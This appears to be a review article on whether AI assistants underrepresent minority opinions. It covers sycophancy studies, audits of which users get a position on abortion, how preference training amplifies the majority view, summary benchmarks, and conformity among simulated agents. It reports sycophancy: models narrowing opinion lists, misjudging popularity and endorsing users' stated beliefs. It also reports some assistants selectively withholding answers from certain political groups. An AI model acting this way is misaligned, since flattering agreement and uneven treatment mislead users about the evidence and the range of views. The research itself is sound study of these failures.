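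A model then had to list, in a single reply, a set number of opinions, such as ten, that people might have about the situation. An LLM judge checked which of the Reddit opinions appeared in the list. The researchers compared lists from prompts that gave no view with lists from prompts in which the user stated a belief, using only threads with enough contradictory opinions.

When users revealed a belief, the models covered fewer opinions, leaving out those that opposed that belief. These users had asked for a range of opinions, whereas an assistant asked for advice may have good reason to concentrate on one option.

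The missing opinions are not necessarily minority opinions, since a user with a rare view would not see the majority's opinions. Sycophancy could therefore cause the whole effect without any conformity to the majority.

A user's stated belief also affected how well models judged popularity. In one test, Mundada and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two opinions from the forum about personal conflicts and asked which had received more votes. It was right 77.4% of the time when the user had stated no belief and 71.2% when the user had stated one, although the votes were the same. An assistant that makes this error would misinform users about which opinions are popular, even if it mentioned every opinion.

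Two people checked 100 of the LLM judge's decisions about whether a list contained an opinion, and the judge agreed with them 80% of the time. In most of its errors, the judge was too lenient and accepted a slightly different opinion on the same topic. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency applies to every model, so the comparisons between models still hold. That is reasonable for a large fall in coverage but less so for a small one. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male, and their votes measure one forum's preferences rather than public opinion. The researchers did not compare models before and after preference training, so the experiment cannot show that this training causes the fall.

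Most users do not ask for a list of ten opinions, and one reviewer of the study objected that its format differs from ordinary use. Fu and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence from more typical answers. Commentaries more often left out one side's facts or arguments when the user had stated an opinion.

### Who gets an answer

An assistant can also decline to take a position, and may do so only with some users. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested this in 7,500 conversations with six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza.

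A scripted user first discussed the topic for several turns and revealed a view on it. On abortion, the view was one of five, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a direct answer. In other conversations, the user asked the question immediately, without revealing a view.

Two LLM judges decided whether each answer took a position and, if so, placed it on a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal even if it described several sides at length but endorsed none. This matches the broad meaning of abstention, but a model can then have both a high refusal rate and high coverage. Gemma, for example, typically answered the first question with a long account of both sides.

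Many audits score an abstention as the middle of the scale. A system that never answers would then get the same average as one that tells liberals and conservatives opposite things. *VAL-Bench* (2025) tested models for consistency with 115,000 pairs of prompts, each framing a controversial issue from opposing sides. Claude models scored almost four times as high as GPT models, but refusals explained much of the variation between models.

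To keep these cases apart, Timoneda describes a system's "speech regime", meaning how its willingness to answer and the content of its answers depend on the topic and the user. There are five types:

- An engager answers most users and adapts its position to them.
- A fixed-position system answers most users and gives them all the same position.
- An abstainer takes a position with almost nobody.
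- A selective abstainer answers some groups of users much more often than others.
- A conditional engager seldom answers, but adapts its position to the user when it does.

The table shows the results on abortion. The last column gives the lowest and highest average position that a system expressed to any of the five user groups.

| System | Type | Abstained, user's view unknown | Abstained overall | Average positions |
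|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Engager | 2% | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Conditional engager | 100% | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Conditional engager | 100% | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | Conditional engager | 98% | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Selective abstainer | 100% | 92% | Moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B | Abstainer | 100% | 100% | None |

Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of its answers to strongly conservative users favoured legal abortion and others opposed it, so these users did not always get agreement when they got an answer. GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral abstained more often the more conservative the user was, by 3 to 6 percentage points for each step on the five-level scale. Grok's abstention rate did not depend on the user's view. The systems therefore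 do not all withhold answers from the same political side.

DeepSeek and Mistral never took a position when they had no information about the user, but they took one in roughly a quarter of their answers overall. This resembles the behavior of a passenger on Noelle-Neumann's train who waits to learn what the others think before speaking. The length of the conversation may also have contributed, because users who revealed a view had chatted with the system for several turns before asking the question. Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated earlier conversation can make a model more agreeable.

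A system that abstained from the final question could also have expressed a position earlier in the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, the judges scored the replies systems gave while the user was still describing their view. By the user's last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals, and Mistral's averaged 3.7 and 8.3. Claude's replies to strong conservatives moved to 3.0 at that point, but all of them argued for exceptions, such as for pregnancies resulting from rape. Whether such a reply softens the conservative position or states a common version of it depends on what the user believes about exceptions.

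All six systems adapted readily to the user's taste in pizza, and Timoneda concludes from this that their restraint on politics is a policy rather than a lack of ability. This control shows that the systems can adapt, but not that developers chose which users would get an answer on abortion. Claude's behaviour also depended on the topic. It abstained in 96% of its answers on Catalan independence, with no difference between groups.

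New releases can change who gets an answer. Timoneda had tested Grok 3 with the same script five months earlier, and it gave strongly liberal users positions that averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3 gave them positions between 3.9 and 4.7. If abstentions count as 5, the two versions average 5.1 and 4.7 and look almost the same.

The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems tested. They agreed on 94% of classifications, and the main results held with either judge alone. Claude took a position in only 65 answers, so it is uncertain how far its positions moved with the user. The difference in how often it took a position is much clearer. Like most sycophancy experiments, this one varied what the user thought but not what most people thought, so it cannot show whether any system stayed silent because a position was unpopular.

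### Positions that a model will express on request

A model can leave a position out of its usual answers but still express it when users ask. In 2025, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi proposed a way to study this called the Political Overton Window. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), it maps the boundary between the political views a model will express and those it refuses to. The width of this window is separate from the model's average position. For instance, two models could both lean slightly left by default, while one will write a speech for almost any party and the other refuses everything outside the centre.

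In Pradhan and colleagues' experiment, six models argued for either side of a question at nearly full strength when the user asked them to, which suggests that they will express a wide range of views on the issues tested. But this mainly helps people who already know what to ask for. A resident who has never heard of exempting low-income drivers from a traffic charge will not ask for the case for it, and will learn of the idea from the assistant only if it mentions it unprompted.

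### When a minority view deserves little space

Some positions are rare because the evidence is against them. Giving the claim that global warming is natural as much space as the scientific consensus would mislead readers about the evidence. This error is called false balance, and the risk of making it is a serious objection to treating every omission as a fault.

An answer can cover a minority view without giving it equal space. For example, it can mention that some people doubt human-caused warming and explain why climate scientists reject their arguments. But OvertonBench counts a view as covered only if the people who hold it feel mostly represented. Someone who doubts the science would probably give that answer a low rating, so it could lose points for describing the science accurately.

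Poole-Dayan and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions that people cannot settle by recalling facts. Some of their questions still depend partly on evidence, such as whether social media harms young people and whether aliens exist. They also define an answer as reasonable if it has "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it, and the second condition places popular falsehoods in the Overton window.

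Evidence can settle only the factual parts of an issue, so an assistant could state firmly that human activity is warming the climate and still present several positions on how much today's taxpayers should give up for future generations. If it treated the whole subject as settled, it would leave out the views of people who accept the science but oppose a particular policy.

In Timoneda's audit, four of the six systems (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral) stayed close to the scientific consensus even with strong sceptics, averaging at least 9.8 on a scale where 10 is the consensus. All six condemned Nazism whether or not the user sympathised with it. The abstentions on abortion were therefore not part of a general refusal to take positions.

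Grok averaged 9.6 when it had no information about the user but 6.8 with strong climate sceptics. In roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. This gave a minority view more space only with people who already held it, so it did not widen the range of views anyone encountered. Gemma took a position in just over half of its answers to sceptics, compared with at least 96% of its answers to others. When it abstained, it withheld a well-supported majority view from the users least likely to accept it.

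To tell whether assistants suppress a minority view or justifiably give it little space, researchers would need to compare positions that have similar support in evidence and argument but differ in popularity. OvertonBench compared common and rare views but did not match them for strength of support, and PluralEval and Timoneda's audit varied the user's belief instead. The slight disadvantage of small clusters in OvertonBench could therefore reflect weaker arguments, unusual wording or a real bias against unpopular views.

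Someone also has to decide which positions belong in the comparison. In OvertonBench, participants supplied them, and a view could count even if only one person held it. In WildSCOPE, commenters on a Reddit thread supplied them. Timoneda set targets in advance from surveys, reports by climate scientists and the judgments of the Nuremberg trials, and treated a score between 4 and 6 as neutral on abortion. For the assistants people use, developers make most of these decisions and publish only some of them. Governments can restrict the choice further. China's rules for generative AI, for example, require content to uphold "core socialist values".

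Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers report who proposed the positions, who judged them defensible and how they handled disagreements among the judges. They also suggest using different sets of positions for different groups. Their review covered work published up to October 2026. All four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria used the views of a whole population, and none compared countries or subgroups. A position that is rare in a country may be the usual one in one region or religious community, and a national coverage score would not show whether assistants omit it when members of that community ask.

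## How training on human preferences favours the majority view

Preference training could make an assistant favour common views in two ways. Raters may prefer answers that agree with them, which would teach the assistant to agree with its users. Raters also disagree with one another, and developers usually combine their judgments into a single score for each answer. An assistant that learns to maximise this score may almost always give the answer most raters preferred, even when a large minority preferred another. The text a model learns from before preference training may add to the effect, because common views appear in it more often than rare ones.

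### Whether raters reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined what raters reward, using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression estimated how much each feature influenced the raters' choices. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

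Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the top one. The effect was small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that predicted ratings during Claude 2's training. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and a truthful one that did not. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions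 themselves, so some of the reward for sycophancy probably comes from raters who miss errors rather than raters who enjoy agreement.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for social sycophancy, or protecting the user's self-image, such as by reassuring them or avoiding direct criticism. Across 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Indirect advice was also slightly more common among preferred answers (58% versus 54%). Raters showed no significant preference for answers that accepted the user's framing. Unlike the regression, this comparison does not control for other features of the answers, so it may overstate or understate the reward for social sycophancy.

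Some of the agreement that raters reward is deserved, since an assistant should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to separate deserved from undeserved agreement in three datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

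| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and concentrated in cases where agreement is often appropriate. This describes HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models. Those users rewarded agreement most when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Raters in both datasets favoured agreement with contested moral claims at least as much as agreement with valid factual ones. The preference nearly disappeared in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture diverse values. How much raters reward agreement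 therefore seems to depend on who they are and what researchers ask them to judge.

Even a weak preference in the data can change the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition under which preference training initially pushes a model towards endorsing the user's belief. This happens when, among all the answers the model might give before that training, those that endorse the belief earn a higher average reward than the rest. Such reward gaps were common in the paper's experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

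LLM judges can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. But the researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

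All of this evidence concerns agreement with the user, not with the majority. A reward model is normally given the conversation and the answer, but not the rater's opinions. If the user's message reveals a view, the reward model can learn that raters prefer answers that match it. If it doesn't, raters may still prefer answers close to their own opinions, but the reward model can only learn how often raters as a group choose each answer.

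### One score for raters who disagree

The reward model gives each answer y a number r(y), its reward. In standard RLHF, developers fit these numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which links the rewards of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

They then train the assistant to give answers with high rewards, subject to a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the version they started with. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the reference model gives answer y with probability π_ref(y), the ideal result of training is

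π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the rewards change the model more.

In an invented example, 70% of raters prefer answer A, which supports charging drivers to enter a city, and 30% prefer answer B, which opposes it. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces this split if

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

Suppose the reference model gives the two answers equally often. After training, the ratio of B answers to A answers is (3/7) to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the model gives B 30% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer B. At β = 0.1, the ratio is (3/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0002, so the model gives B about 0.02% of the time.

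The table shows how often the trained model gives B in this case and in two others.

| β | 30% of raters prefer B, even start | 30% prefer B, model starts with B at 10% | 49% prefer B, even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 4.5% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 40% |

A narrow majority gains much less than a large one at these values of β. But Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, the model would always give the majority's preferred answer, even if the majority were only 51%.

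The calculation assumes that A and B are the only possible answers, that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly and that training reaches the ideal result. In practice, developers can stop training early, which leaves the model closer to its starting point. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. A value of 0.1 is therefore not extreme in itself. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models often overfit their data, in which case β may partly correct the scale. The example also assumes that the user's message contains no hint of their opinion. If it did, the reward model could learn to favour A for some users and B for others, which would lead to sycophancy.

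Nearly eliminating B is an improvement if B is a factual error that 30% of raters missed. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods treat disagreement as this kind of noise around a shared truth. But on a question such as the traffic charge, the same procedure nearly eliminates a position that 30% of raters preferred. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for ignoring a minority group's preferences when they matter ethically, and argues that no single training procedure is likely to suit every quality developers want.

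Real ratings are also a poor guide to how people's opinions are divided. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often rate answers without having a settled opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's judgment about harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The majority view that training amplifies may therefore depend partly on careless or improvised ratings.

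### What researchers have proved

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They prove that it can occur even when the reward model represents raters perfectly. The cause is the training objective, which multiplies the raters' preferences by the reference model's existing leanings. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however many raters like it. Replacing the KL divergence in the objective with other measures from the same broad family does not remove the problem.

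Their experiments illustrate this less well than the proof does. When they drew two answers at random from Llama 2 7B, the model usually assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other. They suggest that length may be responsible, since every additional word lowers the probability of an exact text. A model can word the same position in countless ways, so it can almost stop producing one text and still express the position in that text.

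*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that where groups of people disagree, standard RLHF can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, can do the same. In the example with β = 0.1, the odds against B grow about 2,000-fold. According to the proof, the cause is the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference model and also keeps its answers varied. Because β controls both, developers who weaken the penalty to improve the model's answers also make them less varied.

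The majority does not always win when there are more than two answers. The Borda count is a voting rule from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. It scores an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count.

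*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, red second and green last. The other two rank red first, green second and blue last. A colour gets a point each time a person prefers it to another colour, so red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. Training would favour red, although three of the five people prefer blue.

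Red wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. On a contested issue, a cautious answer that few raters dislike could beat the outspoken answer that most of them prefer. This might partly explain why several assistants abstained so often on abortion in Timoneda's audit, but a deliberate policy by their developers would explain it equally well.

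A reward model can even rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the Bradley–Terry model and many related methods can fail basic requirements for a fair voting rule, including this one, when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The unanimous preference can be lost because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

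Halpern and colleagues report that when several people rate the same pair of answers, developers often keep only the majority's verdict, which removes the disagreement before training begins. The data on the traffic charge would then show A beating B every time. The reward gap could grow far beyond 0.85, and even β = 1 would no longer keep B at 30%. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups, and other work in which the raters' demographic make-up changed how the trained model behaved. Training favours the majority view among raters, who may not resemble the people using the assistant.

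Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Raters will choose each of two answers about half the time if everyone is indifferent, or if the population is evenly split between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish these situations. A minority that cares deeply about an issue therefore counts for no more than a minority of the same size that barely cares.

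### Common views in the training text

If the training text defends A much more often than B, the reference model will probably do the same. In the middle column of the table, the reference model gives B 10% of the time, and the trained model gives it only 4.5% of the time at β = 1, although 30% of raters prefer it.

A reference model that leans towards B has the opposite effect, but the effect is small when the penalty is weak. If B started at 70%, it would end at 50% with β = 1 and at 0.05% with β = 0.1. To end at 30% with β = 0.1, B would have to start at about 99.95%. Pretraining therefore matters most when the penalty is strong, or when the training text contains so little of a view that the model almost never expresses it.

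The model's initial tendencies can also influence the ratings. Raters often compare answers that the model produced, so they may never see a position that the model seldom takes. A common position may appear many times in slightly different words. Suppose the five people choosing colours had four equally good versions of blue instead of one. Counting ties as half a point, each version of blue would score 13.5 and red would score 13, so blue would now win even though nobody changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a known weakness of the Borda count that Bradley–Terry training shares.

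Some evidence suggests that earlier stages of training contribute to sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy increased during that stage. The evidence is less direct for minority views, because a view's frequency in text can differ from its popularity. A view held by a small group that publishes a lot may appear more often in the training text than one that millions hold but seldom write about.

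### Whether one long answer can replace several different ones

The calculations so far assume that each answer takes one side. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that a trained model may instead combine several views in one answer. Its answers would then differ less from one another because each would cover more views. A model that used to support the traffic charge in seven answers out of ten and oppose it in three might now explain both positions every time, so a user who asks once would be better informed than before.

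Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. The main test used 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, with five answers to each. The assistant's answers resembled one another more closely than the original model's and were about 11 times as long. The original model mostly answered yes or no, whereas the assistant usually presented both sides. When an answer from the original model contained information that the assistant's answer lacked, GPT-4 tended to rate that answer as unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent loss of diversity occurs because the assistant leaves out low-quality content and combines information that the original model spreads across several answers.

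This is a good reason not to treat every fall in variety as suppression, but the experiment could easily have missed the loss of a rare view. It checked only for the loss of information that appeared in the original model's answers, so it could not detect the loss of a view absent from them. GPT-4, which had also gone through preference training, decided what was helpful and might have marked down unpopular positions. An answer that presents "both" sides of a yes-or-no question may also omit every position between them. And because the comparison covers all of the assistant's training, it does not isolate the effect of human preferences.

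The low coverage scores in OvertonBench suggest that models do not merge many views into one answer. But the benchmark did not test any model before and after preference training, so it does not refute Lake and colleagues. The models might have covered even fewer views before that training.

The OvertonBench results also fit poorly with the simple 70/30 calculation. That calculation predicts that the majority's view will dominate, but most of the models often failed to represent even the largest group. The Borda result fits better, since an answer that few people object to may also be one in which few people recognise their own view. Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by collecting people's positions on an issue, then counting how many of those positions appear in a model's answers before and after preference training, both within single answers and across many.

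## Loss of minority opinions in summaries, agent groups and the output of many models

When a model summarises a set of comments, researchers can compare the summary with the comments to see which opinions it left out. To check an ordinary answer for missing opinions, they first have to find out what people think about the question. Researchers have also looked for lost opinions in groups of models that respond to one another and in the combined output of many models.

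### Summaries of what people wrote

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing summaries of public consultations. It contains 3,000 written opinions, with 300 Americans answering each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the participant's life.

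Five models wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. New participants gave 4,500 ratings of the summaries. Each participant wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

The researchers trained a small judge model on most of the ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

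The study of minority opinions covered two of the ten questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. For each, 1,000 more Americans gave their opinion and said whether they thought it differed from that of most people in the United States. Every model's summaries were less representative of people who thought their opinion differed than of everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on the judge's scale from 0 to 1. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on that scale, so the gaps are up to about two-thirds of a point on tariffs and about one-sixth on AI.

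These scores are the judge's predictions, not ratings by the people concerned. The judge's scores for representation had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human ratings on opinions and summaries it had not seen in training. That is only a moderate correlation, though general-purpose LLM judges did worse. The judge might also give unusual opinions low scores because it saw few like them in training.

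People can also be wrong about whether their opinion is unusual. One participant who said they held a minority opinion on tariffs had written that they were unsure of the effects and that more data was needed, as had many others. The people who felt unusual did speak, unlike the silent minority in Noelle-Neumann's theory, but the summaries still represented them less well. The researchers note that these participants tended to express themselves less confidently, so the models may have neglected their comments because they were vague, not because they were unpopular.

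The researchers therefore tried a second definition, using software to find comments whose meaning was far from that of other comments. On tariffs, they searched separately among comments from people who expected a positive effect, a negative effect or neither. In one comment found this way, a person welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race. The comments found with this method scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Across all ten questions the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 when the researchers picked comments at random. The average gap for each model ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040.

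The two definitions picked out mostly different people, with an overlap below 10%. Neither compares the less popular side of a question with the more popular one. Someone on the less popular side who gives a common reason counts as ordinary under the second definition, and also under the first if they believe that most people agree with them. The study therefore shows that summaries slightly underrepresent unusual comments and people who believe their views are unusual, which is not quite the same as underrepresenting minority positions.

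The random comparison rules out the size of the minority group as the cause of the gap. It does not show that a better summary would have closed the gap, because rare comments may be harder for anyone to represent and the benchmark has no human-written summaries for comparison.

A short summary of 1,000 comments also has to leave something out. Justified representation, a standard from social choice theory, limits what it may omit. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) applies this standard to choosing a few statements from a large consultation. If an organiser picks k statements to represent n people, the standard requires that in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement, at least one person approves of a statement on the list.

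With 1,000 people and five statements, this standard protects groups of 200 or more. In the invented city with five positions on traffic, the 5% who want to ban private cars would have a claim to a place on a list of 20 statements but not on a list of five. DeliberationBank reports average scores, which do not show whether the summaries left out any group the standard would protect.

### Agents that rate films in turn

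A summary lacks the feedback loop of a spiral of silence, but researchers can create that loop with a group of AI agents. In these experiments, an agent is a model that answers in turn, usually after seeing some information about the other agents' answers. All the agents in a group normally run on the same model.

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the theory in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*. In each simulation, 100 agents rated a film from 1 to 10, one after another. The films came out after 12 January 2025, so that the models would not know them from training. Every agent received the title, genre and a plot summary. Some also received a persona (such as a computer enthusiast who wants to improve their machine's performance), the average of all earlier ratings, or both.

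They counted ratings of 6 or more as positive and the rest as negative. After k ratings, the size of the majority is

majority share = max(positive share, negative share),

where both shares include every rating so far. If this number keeps rising, one side is becoming more dominant. Zhong and colleagues also measured how tightly the last 30 ratings clustered.

| Information besides the film | What happened |
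|---|---|
| Persona and average rating | The majority share tended to rise, and the final ratings clustered closely |
| Average rating only | Whichever side led at the start stayed ahead, with almost identical ratings |
| Persona only | Ratings varied, with no clear trend |
| Neither | Almost all ratings were positive and nearly identical |

With GPT-4o mini, for instance, agents that had both personas and the average were divided at first about a film called *Norma*. Once one side gained a small lead, the lead grew quickly and the other side almost disappeared. When the agents had only personas, neither side gained a lasting advantage. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a spiral of silence can emerge without any fear of isolation if the agents start with different opinions and can see what the group thinks.

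The experiment shows conformity, but it can't show whether agents with unpopular opinions stay silent, because the prompt told each agent to reply with a single whole number and none could decline to rate the film. An agent that would have given a 3 on its own but gave a 7 after seeing the average changed its answer rather than withholding it. A test of silence would have to let agents decline and check whether those with an unpopular opinion declined more often.

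The conformity may also have been reasonable. The agents had not seen the film and knew only its plot and genre, so the average rating was probably the best evidence they had of its quality. The prompt called it the "movie average rating" and did not say it came from other agents. Relying on the rating resembles checking reviews before choosing a film, which is informational influence, and the experiment gives no reason to assume anything like social pressure.

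Even the rising majority share is weaker evidence of a spiral than it seems, because it includes every earlier rating and can keep climbing long after agents have stopped changing their behaviour. If five of the first ten ratings are positive and all of the next 90 are, the majority share rises from 50% to 95%, although the last 90 agents all behaved in the same way. Zhong and colleagues began each sequence with ten random ratings, so some of the increase could have arisen like this. The condition with personas alone produced no clear trend, which confirms that the average rating mattered, but not that its influence grew as the majority did.

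One of the two trend measures, the rank correlation between the majority share and time, is also unreliable here. Zhong and colleagues treat a value close to 1 as a sign of a spiral, and they found such values when agents had both kinds of information. But the correlation was also close to 1 when agents had neither, even though the share of positive ratings in their example of that condition was 100% throughout. The other measure, the Mann–Kendall statistic, distinguishes the conditions better. It tended to be positive with both kinds of information and was close to zero with neither.

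The models tested were GPT-4o mini and five small open-weight models of 1.5 to about 16 billion parameters, all now old. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with current assistants, or with political opinions instead of film ratings.

### How a majority grows in a group of agents

In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured more precisely how strongly agents follow a majority. They gave agents a choice between two options with no reason to prefer either. Each agent started with a random option. The researchers then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what all the others currently preferred and asked it to choose again. The agents remembered nothing from earlier rounds, and no instruction told them to agree. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes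 the method in detail.

Let m be the share of agents that prefer the first option minus the share that prefer the second. It is 0 when the group is evenly split, and 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent picks the first option closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, depends on the model and the size of the group. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random.

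β = 1 is the tipping point above which a small lead tends to grow. If 60% of the group prefers the first option, then m = 0.2. An agent with β = 1 picks that option about 60% of the time, which leaves the split roughly as it was. With β = 2 the figure is 69%, and with β = 3 it is 77%. Full agreement requires a somewhat higher β, because random choices keep a few agents on the other side.

In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Agents' tendency to follow the majority generally weakened as groups grew, so most models had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still had a strong tendency to follow the majority in groups of 1,000, the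 largest tested. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

When a group settles on one of two meaningless options, it loses nothing of value, and agreeing can be useful. The result would matter more for minority opinions if agents also followed the majority when they would otherwise choose a different position.

Some of the same researchers tested this on contested issues. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions on topics from social justice to environmental policy. The formula needed one more number, h, for the model's own leaning:

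P(m) = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

When h is positive, the model favours the first position. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, agents choose that position 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 8% of the time when 90% of the group holds the other position. A group that starts with this 90% majority will usually stay there, even though the same group would have moved towards the first position from an even split. With β = 2, a majority against the model's leaning can last only if h is below about 0.27, and with a higher h the group eventually moves back to the first position.

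One pair of opposing positions was gender self-identification and classification by biological sex. From an even split, groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always moved towards self-identification. When 35 of the 50 started out favouring classification by biological sex, some groups moved towards self-identification and others away from it. When 45 did, nearly all the groups settled on classification by biological sex. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B, however, always returned to self-identification. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, Gemma's agents ended up favouring renewable energy from every starting point, so the outcome depends on both the model and the issue.

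For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group can remain stuck on the side it would not otherwise choose. The share was 60% for the Gemini model and 30% for the ChatGPT model. Further simulations tested 20 pairs per model, with ten runs for each pair, and the formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call a stuck group "misaligned", meaning only that it would have chosen the other side from an even start. They did not establish which side is right or which one most people prefer. They also warn that small numbers of hostile agents could push a group past a tipping point, but the number in their main example was not small. They added 35 agents that never changed their position to a group of 50, so the added agents made up 41% of the total. The group kept its new position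 after those agents were removed.

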